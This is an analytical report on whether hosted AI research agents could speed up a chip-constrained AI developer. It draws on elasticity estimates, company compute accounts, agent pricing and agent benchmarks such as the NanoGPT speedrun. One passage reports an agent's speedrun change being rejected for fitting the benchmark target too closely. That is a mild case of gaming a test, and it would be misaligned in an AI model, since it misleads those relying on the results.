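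In the real data, compute similarly became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Either compute and labor are substitutes and the companies bought more compute because it had become cheaper, or they are complements and the companies paid more for compute because they could not do without it.

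Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on several subsets of the data and with other ways of measuring the inputs.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this understates how much the raw-compute version differs. Its elasticity is 0.89, which is below 1 rather than above it. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which brings back a ceiling, although a very high one, and falls inside the range Davidson considers most likely. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of about 0.65, so it does not rule out complements either.

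Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ from 2.58 to roughly zero. The frontier-experiments version has worse data. Experimental compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also means that the equation explains training compute per employee partly by training compute itself, which helps account for its very close fit (an R² of 0.98) and makes the elasticity depend on how headcounts moved with prices.

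If the paper's simulated standard errors are taken at face value, the 95% interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and reaches up to about 0.7 for frontier experiments. The manufacturing estimate that sceptics favor is at the edge of the second interval. Davidson's preferred range, which corresponds to elasticities between 0.83 and 1, falls between the two intervals. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive and suggests that companies run randomized experiments.

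### What each answer would mean for a recipient

If the raw-compute estimate were right, the claim that a recipient cannot run enough experiments would mostly fail. With α = 0.5, ten times the labor on the same chips would make research 4.6 times as fast. A recipient with a tenth of the leader's experimental compute could match the leader's starting pace with 2.5 times the leader's starting labor, compared with 10 times at ρ = 0.

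Under the same formula, however, a recipient with no experimental compute could match the leader by using 3.1 times as much labor. That is not believable, because researchers in this field have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. At best, the estimate applies to modest changes from the mix of people and chips that these companies actually used.

At the other extreme, with an elasticity of zero, more labor of the same kind adds nothing. The recipient's agents would spend their time waiting for experiments, as Athanor's did. Better labor could still help by raising x. In Whitfill and Wu's example, x is 1,000 for researchers who can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the frontier size. They hold x constant, which assumes that AI systems extrapolate no better than people. If hosted agents doubled x, a recipient with labor to spare would double its pace of research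 without more chips.

In the paper's growth equation, new ideas can become harder to find as algorithms improve, which qualifies both cases. If labor and compute are substitutes, a developer that runs its own agents can make up for this, because its discoveries let it run more of them. A recipient on a fixed budget gets no extra hosted agents from its discoveries. Even in the optimistic case, hosting would therefore speed up the recipient's progress at first, but that progress would then gradually slow unless the provider cut its prices or improved its agents.

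No company in the panel has been in such a recipient's position. Compute per employee rose over the decade, whereas hosted agents would lower it by increasing labor perhaps a hundredfold on the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic grew their headcounts two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, but their compute was growing as well. The CES formula is symmetric, so it converts evidence about abundant compute into a prediction about abundant labor, but the panel provides no test of whether that step is valid.

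Whitfill and Wu allow for permanent differences between companies, as economists usually do with panel data, so they compare each company only with itself over time. Their estimates therefore leave out the contrast between DeepSeek and its American rivals, which might have offered a closer comparison because DeepSeek is short of advanced chips. For DeepSeek, they use only its own changes since 2023.

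*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) avoids the small sample by using decades of American data, but it assumes the answer to the main question of how compute and labor combine to produce progress. It compares computing capacity and computer-science employment with papers, patents and benchmark results. Computing capacity doubled roughly every two years, but papers and patents doubled only every ten. The paper explains the difference with a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute has a weight of 0.20, taken from the share of income that American research organizations do not spend on pay.

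With that weight, a recipient with a tenth of the leader's chips would need only 1.8 times the leader's labor to keep up. But the Cobb-Douglas form assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so the fit to history is not evidence that labor can replace compute that well. The weight also describes research organizations in general, most of which spend a much smaller share of their budgets on computing than AI developers do. Benchmark results have also improved faster than the model predicts, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing has grown, whereas their model holds it constant.

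### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single quantity that benefits every developer equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They measured how much each innovation reduced the compute needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Earlier work had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

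For small models, Gundlach and colleagues found an efficiency gain of only about 20-fold. Including published estimates for innovations they did not test raised the total, but it stayed below 100-fold. At the scale of the largest training runs of 2023, they estimated a gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain depended on scale.

Two changes were responsible for most of this. First, developers replaced the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, with the transformer, which today's models use. In the first version of the paper, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at the lowest accuracy level compared and 26 times as efficient at a higher one. The second change corrected how developers divided their training compute between larger models and more data, which matters most in very large runs.

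Most of the remaining innovations helped models of every size by a similar, small amount, and their effects overlapped. When the team reversed four at once, the model became 1.3 times less efficient, compared with the 3.4 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. A recipient whose agents find many small improvements one at a time may likewise gain less from combining them than the individual tests suggest.

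Cunningham and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. At the 2.1-fold rate in the current version of Gundlach's paper, the frontier figure would be 41-fold, still about five times the gain at small scale.

Few recipients are as far from the frontier as these experiments were. Gundlach's transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the largest training runs of 2023 used roughly a hundred thousand times more compute. A recipient with a tenth of the leader's chips is much closer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses the first version of Gundlach's paper, puts the transformer's advantage at about 6-fold in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly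 doubled it. At that rate, a recipient with a tenth of the leader's training compute would have gained about half as much from the switch to transformers. That loss adds to the tenfold shortage itself, but it is far smaller than the difference in benefit between tiny models and frontier ones.

Some of the measured progress also needed no new ideas. If a developer trains the same transformer design with more compute each year, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, and the usual method counts that growth as algorithmic progress. In one of Gundlach's examples, a series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Forethought calculates that holding training runs at 10^18 operations would have reduced the gain between 2017 and 2025 from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, almost all of it from the transformer. Extra researchers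 could not have made up the difference on fixed hardware, at least not with the methods the field discovered.

Scale may also affect discovery. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method can look modest or even harmful in small trials and show a large benefit only after a developer has committed a lot of compute. The transformer would probably have passed a small trial, since a sixfold gain was larger than that of any other single change the team measured. They could also detect, using only small models, that the advantage grew with scale. They had hindsight, but this suggests that a recipient's agents could identify at least some large-scale methods by testing them at several small sizes and extrapolating.

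These findings are more certain in direction than in size. In Gundlach's own sensitivity tests, the total gain at the 2023 frontier ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have worked out how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. Forethought, however, argues that the paper understates how much the gains depend on scale. The paper's first version puts the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, at twofold for every size, but two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with compute.

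The experiments cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody has produced comparable measurements for reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent improvement in AI systems. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a model must solve some problems by itself before training can reinforce its successes. This matters for a recipient like the Athanor project, whose agents made their gains in the later stages of training.

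### Better algorithms without the chips to use them

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress with the equation C = A × T, where C is a model's capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A is then as good as doubling the chips, whoever makes the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues consider Gundlach's results conclusive evidence against this equation, although they still rely on it for their own calibration. In an appendix, they offer an extreme alternative:

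C = min(A, T) × T

The first factor is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Suppose a recipient has T = 10, a leader has T = 100, and hosted agents help both improve their algorithms from A = 10 to A = 100.

| Developer | Equation | C at A = 10 | C at A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (T = 10) | A × T | 100 | 1,000 |
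| Recipient (T = 10) | min(A, T) × T | 100 | 100 |
| Leader (T = 100) | A × T | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Leader (T = 100) | min(A, T) × T | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With the usual equation, both become ten times as capable and the leader stays ten times ahead. With the alternative, the recipient gains nothing from the same discovery and the leader's advantage grows to a hundredfold. Once both have all the algorithms they can use, capability equals T², so a tenth of the chips gives a hundredth of the capability. (C is an abstract index, and a hundredth of it need not mean a hundredth of the practical usefulness.)

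The recipient can fail in this way even with unlimited hosted labor and enough experimental compute to find every improvement, because it may still lack the chips to benefit from them. Hosting would then not address what was holding the recipient back. A recipient whose algorithms lag behind its hardware is better placed. If it starts with A = 2 and T = 10, research can make it five times as capable before the limit applies.

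Cunningham and colleagues do not present the equation as realistic, and Gundlach's figures show a less severe effect. Progress at small scale was slow but did not stop, and a tenfold shortage of compute seems to have halved the benefit of the transformer.

They also suggest that history may exaggerate the problem, because researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. Without that growth, researchers would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. A developer that expected its compute to stay fixed might instead research how to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. A recipient would do this by giving hosted agents a different research program from the leader's.

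There is some evidence that such a program could succeed. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful. At least one kind of improvement therefore favors developers with few chips. But Forethought also suggests that each level of compute has its own set of possible improvements, which researchers explore more thoroughly as that level becomes common. A recipient behind the frontier would be searching a set that others had already explored, although with abundant labor it might find what they missed.

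Gundlach and colleagues' 20-fold figure for small models is better read as a lower bound on what research aimed at small training runs could have achieved. They mostly tested innovations that modern language models have kept, so they probably left out methods that helped small models but lost their value at scale. The modest gain is therefore weaker evidence against directed research than it might seem, even though academics have had good reasons to improve small training runs for years.

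## Company accounts of research compute and the cost of agents

The gain from hosting depends on how much of a recipient's research hardware its agents would otherwise occupy and on what the provider charges for them. Economic models take both as given. AI companies publish little about either, but a few filings, press reports and company statements give rough estimates.

### Where research compute goes

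The most useful figures come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter article, compares the two companies with OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Final runs | Everything else |
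|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct. 2024 – Sept. 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. This category is a little broader than experimental compute, but the two mostly overlap.

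OpenAI has not published its own split. Epoch AI took the company's total compute expenses for 2024 from press reports and estimated the cost of the final run behind each model that OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the research totals come from the listing documents, so Denain and Wu estimated only the final runs. They divided the number of operations behind each model by the number that an H800 (Nvidia's version of the H100 for China) performs in an hour, then multiplied the GPU hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. Developers pay for a model months before they release it, so the estimates match each year of spending with models from a 12-month period that starts one quarter later.

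MiniMax's share is the least certain. One video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without the Hailuo family the share falls to about 12%. A separate Epoch AI table gives almost the same research total, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025, which would put the annual rate closer to $190 million. Z.ai's total excludes hardware the company owns. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, final runs account for a larger share of computing than of spending.

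A follower should need fewer experiments than a leader, because it can learn which ideas work from publications, rumors and the leader's models. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI argues elsewhere that copying has clearly not removed the need for experiments, since both Chinese companies still spend much more on them than on final runs. Hosted agents do not reduce spending on experiments, which remains the largest expense.

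The same accounts suggest that the earlier example was generous in assuming that the recipient had a tenth of the leader's chips. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 23 times what Z.ai later spent in a year and 35 times what MiniMax spent. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a recipient with a thirty-fifth of the leader's experimental compute would reach 16% of the leader's starting pace with unlimited labor, while one with a tenth would reach 57%. China's largest developers are better equipped than Z.ai and MiniMax, but they have not published comparable accounts.

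The accounts can also be used to estimate α, the weight on compute. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of the year. If final runs took the shares in the table, experiments made up about 70% of each company's combined spending on experiments and staff. Under the rule from Cunningham and colleagues that an input's cost share equals its elasticity, α would be about 0.7 for both companies. Unlimited labor could then speed up their research by at most 2.4 times if ρ is −0.4, or 6 times if ρ is −0.2.

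If anything, 0.7 is too low, because not all of the staff do research. The rule also assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants, but a company that cannot get enough chips spends less on them than their value to its research would justify.

### How much hardware hosting could free

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it disclosed that the share of its compute allocated to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold over six months and its own agentic token use about 22-fold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. If total compute did not shrink, compute per token rose at least four- to fivefold, perhaps because staff moved to larger models or gave their agents more to read. The two figures may also cover different kinds of work.

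Neither figure gives a level. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, coding inference must have started at 1% or less to rise 100-fold, but it could have gone from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%. A final share of 5% has very different implications for hosting than one of 50%. The table gives the maximum speedup from hosting, 1/(1−s), for three possible agent shares, s, and shows how much of each Chinese company's annual research compute the agents would occupy at home.

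| Agent share | Largest possible speedup | Freed at MiniMax | Freed at Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | $7 million | $11 million |
| 30% | 1.43 times | $42 million | $65 million |
| 50% | 2 times | $71 million | $108 million |

The limit is somewhat higher for a company that protects its final training runs and lets agents displace only experiments. At MiniMax, agents that took 30% of all research compute would use 39% of the compute left after the final runs, and hosting them abroad could speed up experimental research by a factor of up to 1.63.

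In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that outsiders could use to follow AI development. The company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At 12%, the largest possible speedup from hosting agents abroad is 1.14 times. It would be smaller if Anthropic's figure includes the experiments that its agents started as well as the inference that runs them.

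A recipient would probably find a use for any chips it freed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an accidental test of this in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model. Within a week, GPU allocation to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they displaced, since the researchers had not chosen to run them before.

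### What hosted labor costs

GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens at launch. At that price, ten thousand agents each writing a million tokens a day would have cost $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year, before any charge for the text they read. OpenAI cut the prices of two smaller models, Terra and Luna, at the end of July 2026, and cut Sol's price to $20 on 21 August. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the $20 price as promotional and available at least through 21 November, so a recipient planning a year of research could not count on it.

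| Model | Price per million output tokens | 10,000 agents for a year | Relative to MiniMax's research compute | Relative to Z.ai's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, at launch | $30 | $110 million | 78% | 51% |
| Sol, from August | $20 | $73 million | 52% | 34% |
| Terra | $12 | $44 million | 31% | 20% |
| Luna | $1.20 | $4.4 million | 3% | 2% |

These sums are small for a leading developer. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. At launch prices, the year of Sol agents would have cost about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a day.

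Real research agents cost more than the example suggests, because they reread their notes, code and logs at every step. Sol's input price is $4 per million tokens, or $0.40 for text the provider has already cached. Athanor's four agents, which used a different model, cost about $62 each per day, including input. Ten thousand agents at that rate would cost $226 million a year, more than either Chinese company spent on research compute. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. A recipient that gave 500 researchers $600 of inference a day would spend $75 million over a year of 250 working days.

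Few recipients could keep 10,000 agents busy with experiments, though. At $2 per GPU hour, MiniMax's research budget pays for about 8,000 GPUs running all year. Each Athanor agent had eight GPUs, and at that ratio 800 to 1,000 agents, costing roughly $20 million a year, would use all of MiniMax's capacity. Additional agents could read papers, check code, analyze old results or argue about which experiment to run next. That may be valuable, but it is also the work for which the returns to extra labor depend most on ρ.

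The companies' statements leave the agents' share of research compute uncertain, but prices allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 at 40%, so about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue went to inference compute. If the same held for Sol, the hardware behind 10,000 agents would cost $44–66 million a year. That would be 31–47% of MiniMax's research compute and 20–30% of Z.ai's, but only about 1% of OpenAI's in 2024. The estimate applies one company's margin to another's model, ignores input and assumes that a domestic model would be as cheap to run. Still, it shows why the 12% at Anthropic is a poor guide to a recipient. Agents that would use a very small share of a leader's compute could take a third of a small developer's chips, and hosting them abroad could then speed up its research by up to about 1.5 times just by freeing that hardware.

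### When the law limits chips and when money does

A recipient that is short only of money gains much less than this. If it can buy or rent as many chips as it can afford, whatever it pays for hosted agents reduces what it can spend on chips for experiments. Hosting then frees hardware only to the extent that the provider's price, including its margin, is lower than what the recipient would spend to run the agents itself.

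Export controls change this because they prevent a recipient from using money to buy more chips. Suppose a recipient has MiniMax's research compute, α = 0.7 and ρ = −0.4, and that 10,000 Sol agents, which cost $73 million at the August price, would raise its research labor tenfold. If the law caps its hardware and it pays for the agents from other funds, all its chips stay on experiments and research goes about 65% faster. If it must pay for them out of a $141 million compute budget, experiments fall by half and research becomes 13% slower than with no agents. The best it can do under that fixed budget is to rent about 2,900 agents for $21 million, which makes research 21% faster.

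The tenfold increase in labor is an assumption, and probably a generous one. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in August 2026, so they would have raised the total about fourfold even if an hour of agent work were as good as an hour of human work. The contrast between the two recipients does not depend on the tenfold figure. A company whose chips are capped can justify renting agents even when they add little, because other uses of the money, such as salaries and data, do not get it more experiments either.

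A cap also makes the freed chips worth more than their market price. At MiniMax, an agent share of 30% would occupy $42 million of hardware at ordinary rental rates, but a company that cannot legally rent more would pay well above those rates for the same hours. Governments may also be willing to pay, since $73 million or even $226 million a year is a minor expense for a state that has been spending heavily on domestic chip production, and agents are available immediately.

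All of this assumes that the cap binds. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research compute. A recipient that can rent chips abroad for its experiments is limited by money rather than by the cap, and would have to weigh spending on agents against spending on GPU hours like any other company.

### Training runs below 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Anthropic released a figure that bears on the claim that a recipient cannot train the models its research makes possible. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The company later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and the other training that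 follows the first stage, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Denain and Wu's method gives a rough cost for such a run on chips available in China. If H800s reach a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 112 million GPU hours, or 50,000 GPUs for three months, and cost about $225 million. The estimate ranges from about $120 million to $560 million across the speeds and prices that Denain and Wu consider. Reinforcement learning would raise the cost because it uses chips less efficiently.

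The full 10^26 operations would therefore have taken about as much compute as Z.ai used for research in a year, and more than MiniMax used. By the same arithmetic, the $27–32 million that each company spent on final runs bought only 1.2 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations, spread over several models. A model that needed 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $67 million, roughly half of MiniMax's annual spending on research compute and a third of Z.ai's. Either company could have trained one by running fewer experiments, and a developer with tens of thousands of GPUs could do it without much sacrifice. In terms of hardware for a single run, the claim about training is wrong for a recipient of that size and many of the Claude models of 2026.

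It may still hold for the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. He guesses that the original Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that efficiency improvements since then would let a developer match it with about 10^26. He also suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from a larger Anthropic model. If so, its own operation count leaves out much of the compute that made it good, and a recipient without such a larger model could not reproduce it with the same number of operations.

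Anthropic can train a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations because it has found efficient algorithms, using a research compute budget of $4.1 billion in 2025 alone. A recipient that used as many operations with worse algorithms would get a worse model, and its budget for finding better algorithms is a small fraction of Anthropic's.

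## Tests of research agents on fixed hardware

A recipient needs to know how much agents can achieve with a fixed number of chips. One way to measure this is to give agents a set number of GPUs and a clear goal, as Athanor did. The best-studied task of this kind is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People have competed in it for two years, so agents' results can be compared with human progress.

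### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants race to train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs until it predicts text with a set accuracy. They may change the training method but not the hardware or the target. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

In July 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, used the contest to introduce the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that cutting the training time by 1% takes a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The estimate is very rough, partly because contestants also borrow from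 other people's research, which took an unknown number of hours.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100s for five days and could spend up to a combined $10,000 on GPU time and model calls. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when retested. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300.

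The agents' gains leveled off well before their budgets ran out. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which it has achieved exactly as much as a person with the same budget, so dividing the horizon by the human cost of a 1% gain gives the agent's percentage improvement at that point. METR calculated horizons for several possible values of that human cost. For GPT-5.5, these horizons imply an improvement of 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400, so roughly quadrupling the spending added only 0.02 percentage points. Opus 4.8 had improved by about 1.3% after $3,300 and gained roughly another 0.2 points in the rest of its run.

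The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer welcomed GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which saved 0.4%, but rejected another change that froze much of the network just before the end of training, because it fitted this one target too closely. Most of the remaining work was what the maintainer called "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings.

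The flattening is weak evidence for a compute bottleneck, because the agents had more hardware than the people they competed with. The two contestants did most of their work on a single GPU, and each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute for all their records. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. In most runs, the agents spent 70–90% of their budgets on experiments, many of which METR considers wasteful. That leaves 10–30% for inference, similar to the shares in Athanor and AlphaLab.

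Newer models have done much better on a related task. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The task is a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Most of the gains come from changes to the optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters. The agents started from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needs 2,600. The table gives the best run for some of the models.

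| Model | Steps needed after one day | Steps needed at the end | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 days | 12% |

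Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and took almost eight more days to make the rest. At $2 per GPU hour, the GPU time for the whole run cost about $3,300. Prime Intellect does not give the cost of the model calls.

For a recipient, the most useful comparison is between different models on the same GPUs. After one day, Fable 5 had saved 280 steps, compared with 165 for Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in the test, and 85 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5 had also saved more steps than Opus 4.8 did in three days. Using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8 therefore had roughly the same effect as tripling the GPU time, which is close to the 2.3-fold advantage over human experts that Jaffe and Sherburn measured for Opus 5.5 on other tasks. This estimate is noisy because two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart, and Prime Intellect continued only the most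 promising of several attempts.

Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared models after equal numbers of experiments, so they gained more from each one. Part of their advantage came from good statistics. Training results vary with the random numbers used at the start, and agents in 42 runs found that testing two methods with the same random numbers let them detect smaller improvements without using more compute. Strong models also repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. One late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps. Weaker models dropped whole groups of ideas after a single failure, and Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of its own bugs.

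Some agents ran small simulations in place of GPU runs, with mixed success. Kimi K3 simulated one operation inside the optimizer and tuned it until the result was almost mathematically perfect. But when it trained a real model, the tuned version did slightly worse than the original. The agent could use simulation to choose which ideas to test, but it still needed the GPUs to find out whether they worked.

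An earlier experiment shows how much agent quality matters. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used about 14,000 H200 hours for some 10,000 training runs and reached 2,930 steps, compared with the human baseline of 2,990 at the time. Three months later, Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in about 1,700 hours, under stricter rules. But none of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes all resembled published ones, and almost every model found similar ideas.

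### Why easy gains run out

Fable 5 reduced the number of training steps by 17%, while the best agent in METR's test reduced training time by 1.5%. Fable 5 is a stronger model, but it also started with a method that was easier to improve. People had already shown that a 21% improvement on that method was possible. METR's agents started with a record that people, and occasionally other agents, had been refining for almost two years.

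Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple account of why this matters. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, the share still undiscovered is:

λe^(−hH − gG) + (1−λ)e^(−hH)

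H and G are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and h and g are the rates at which people and agents find improvements. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it does not help find the improvements in the second, which agents cannot find.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. Agents alone would leave 60% undiscovered, however much the developer spent on them. The developer should also stop paying for agents once they have found five eighths of the improvements within their reach, because after that another dollar achieves more if it goes to a person.

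Running the same agent twice therefore does not double the gain. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent could improve a well-optimized algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Further progress then required people or a stronger model. Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve a small training program on one H100 for two days, with about five minutes for each trial. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training 11% more efficient. Many were adjustments to constants, and Karpathy said they were real improvements he had missed but not groundbreaking research.

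This limit differs from the ceiling in the CES formula, which rises with more chips. More chips do not extend an agent's reach, but a better model does. A recipient would therefore gain each time the provider released a stronger model, but would soon get little from renting more copies of the current one. That weakens the case for hosting as a source of unlimited labor and strengthens the case for it as a source of better labor than the recipient can run at home.

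Under the model, hosted agents also appear more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. A leader that uses the same agents has probably already found most of the improvements the agents can find, and kept them secret. The recipient can rediscover them without the leader's help, but then reaches the same limit. If it has fewer human researchers than the leader, it is also less able to go further.

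Cunningham and Shetty ignore any shortage of compute for experiments and assume that finding one improvement does not make others easier to find. Prime Intellect's results partly contradict the second assumption. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned, found that a different value worked better with its new method, and set a new record. Easy improvements may therefore last longer than their model implies.

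### Savings on existing chips

Agents can also increase the amount of work a recipient's hardware can do by improving the software that runs on it. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the most detailed account of this from inside an AI company, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol helped reduce the cost of running the company's own models.

Sol rewrote OpenAI's kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a GPU. It looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, run in parallel or skip. According to OpenAI, the kernel work reduced the total cost of serving models by 20%, so the same money could pay for 25% more output.

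Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, started its training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If the two gains combined fully, the same hardware would produce about 44% more text, although the savings may overlap.

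OpenAI does not disclose how much its engineers contributed, what they could have achieved without Sol, or how much compute the experiments took. It also sells the model. The savings still mean more than a speedrun record in one respect, because OpenAI measured them on a production system that serves a billion people.

A recipient would get less from similar work, because these savings apply to running models, not training them. In Athanor, evaluating models and generating practice answers took 39% of the available GPU hours. Cutting the GPU time for that work by 20% would free about 8% of the hours, allowing roughly 8% more experiments. Savings on the hosted agents would go to the provider, which might or might not lower its prices.

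An improvement to one kernel can also have a much smaller effect on a whole company. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster. In a separate task, it improved job scheduling across Google's data centers, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The same percentage gain would give a recipient with 8,000 GPUs the equivalent of 56 more, far fewer than Google gained.

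### Speedups that researchers report

AI companies often estimate the effect of agents by asking their researchers how much more they get done. METR cites two such estimates from 2026. Anthropic staff reported a speedup of around fourfold in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, and respondents to METR's own survey reported around twofold. Both Anthropic and METR urge great caution in interpreting these numbers.

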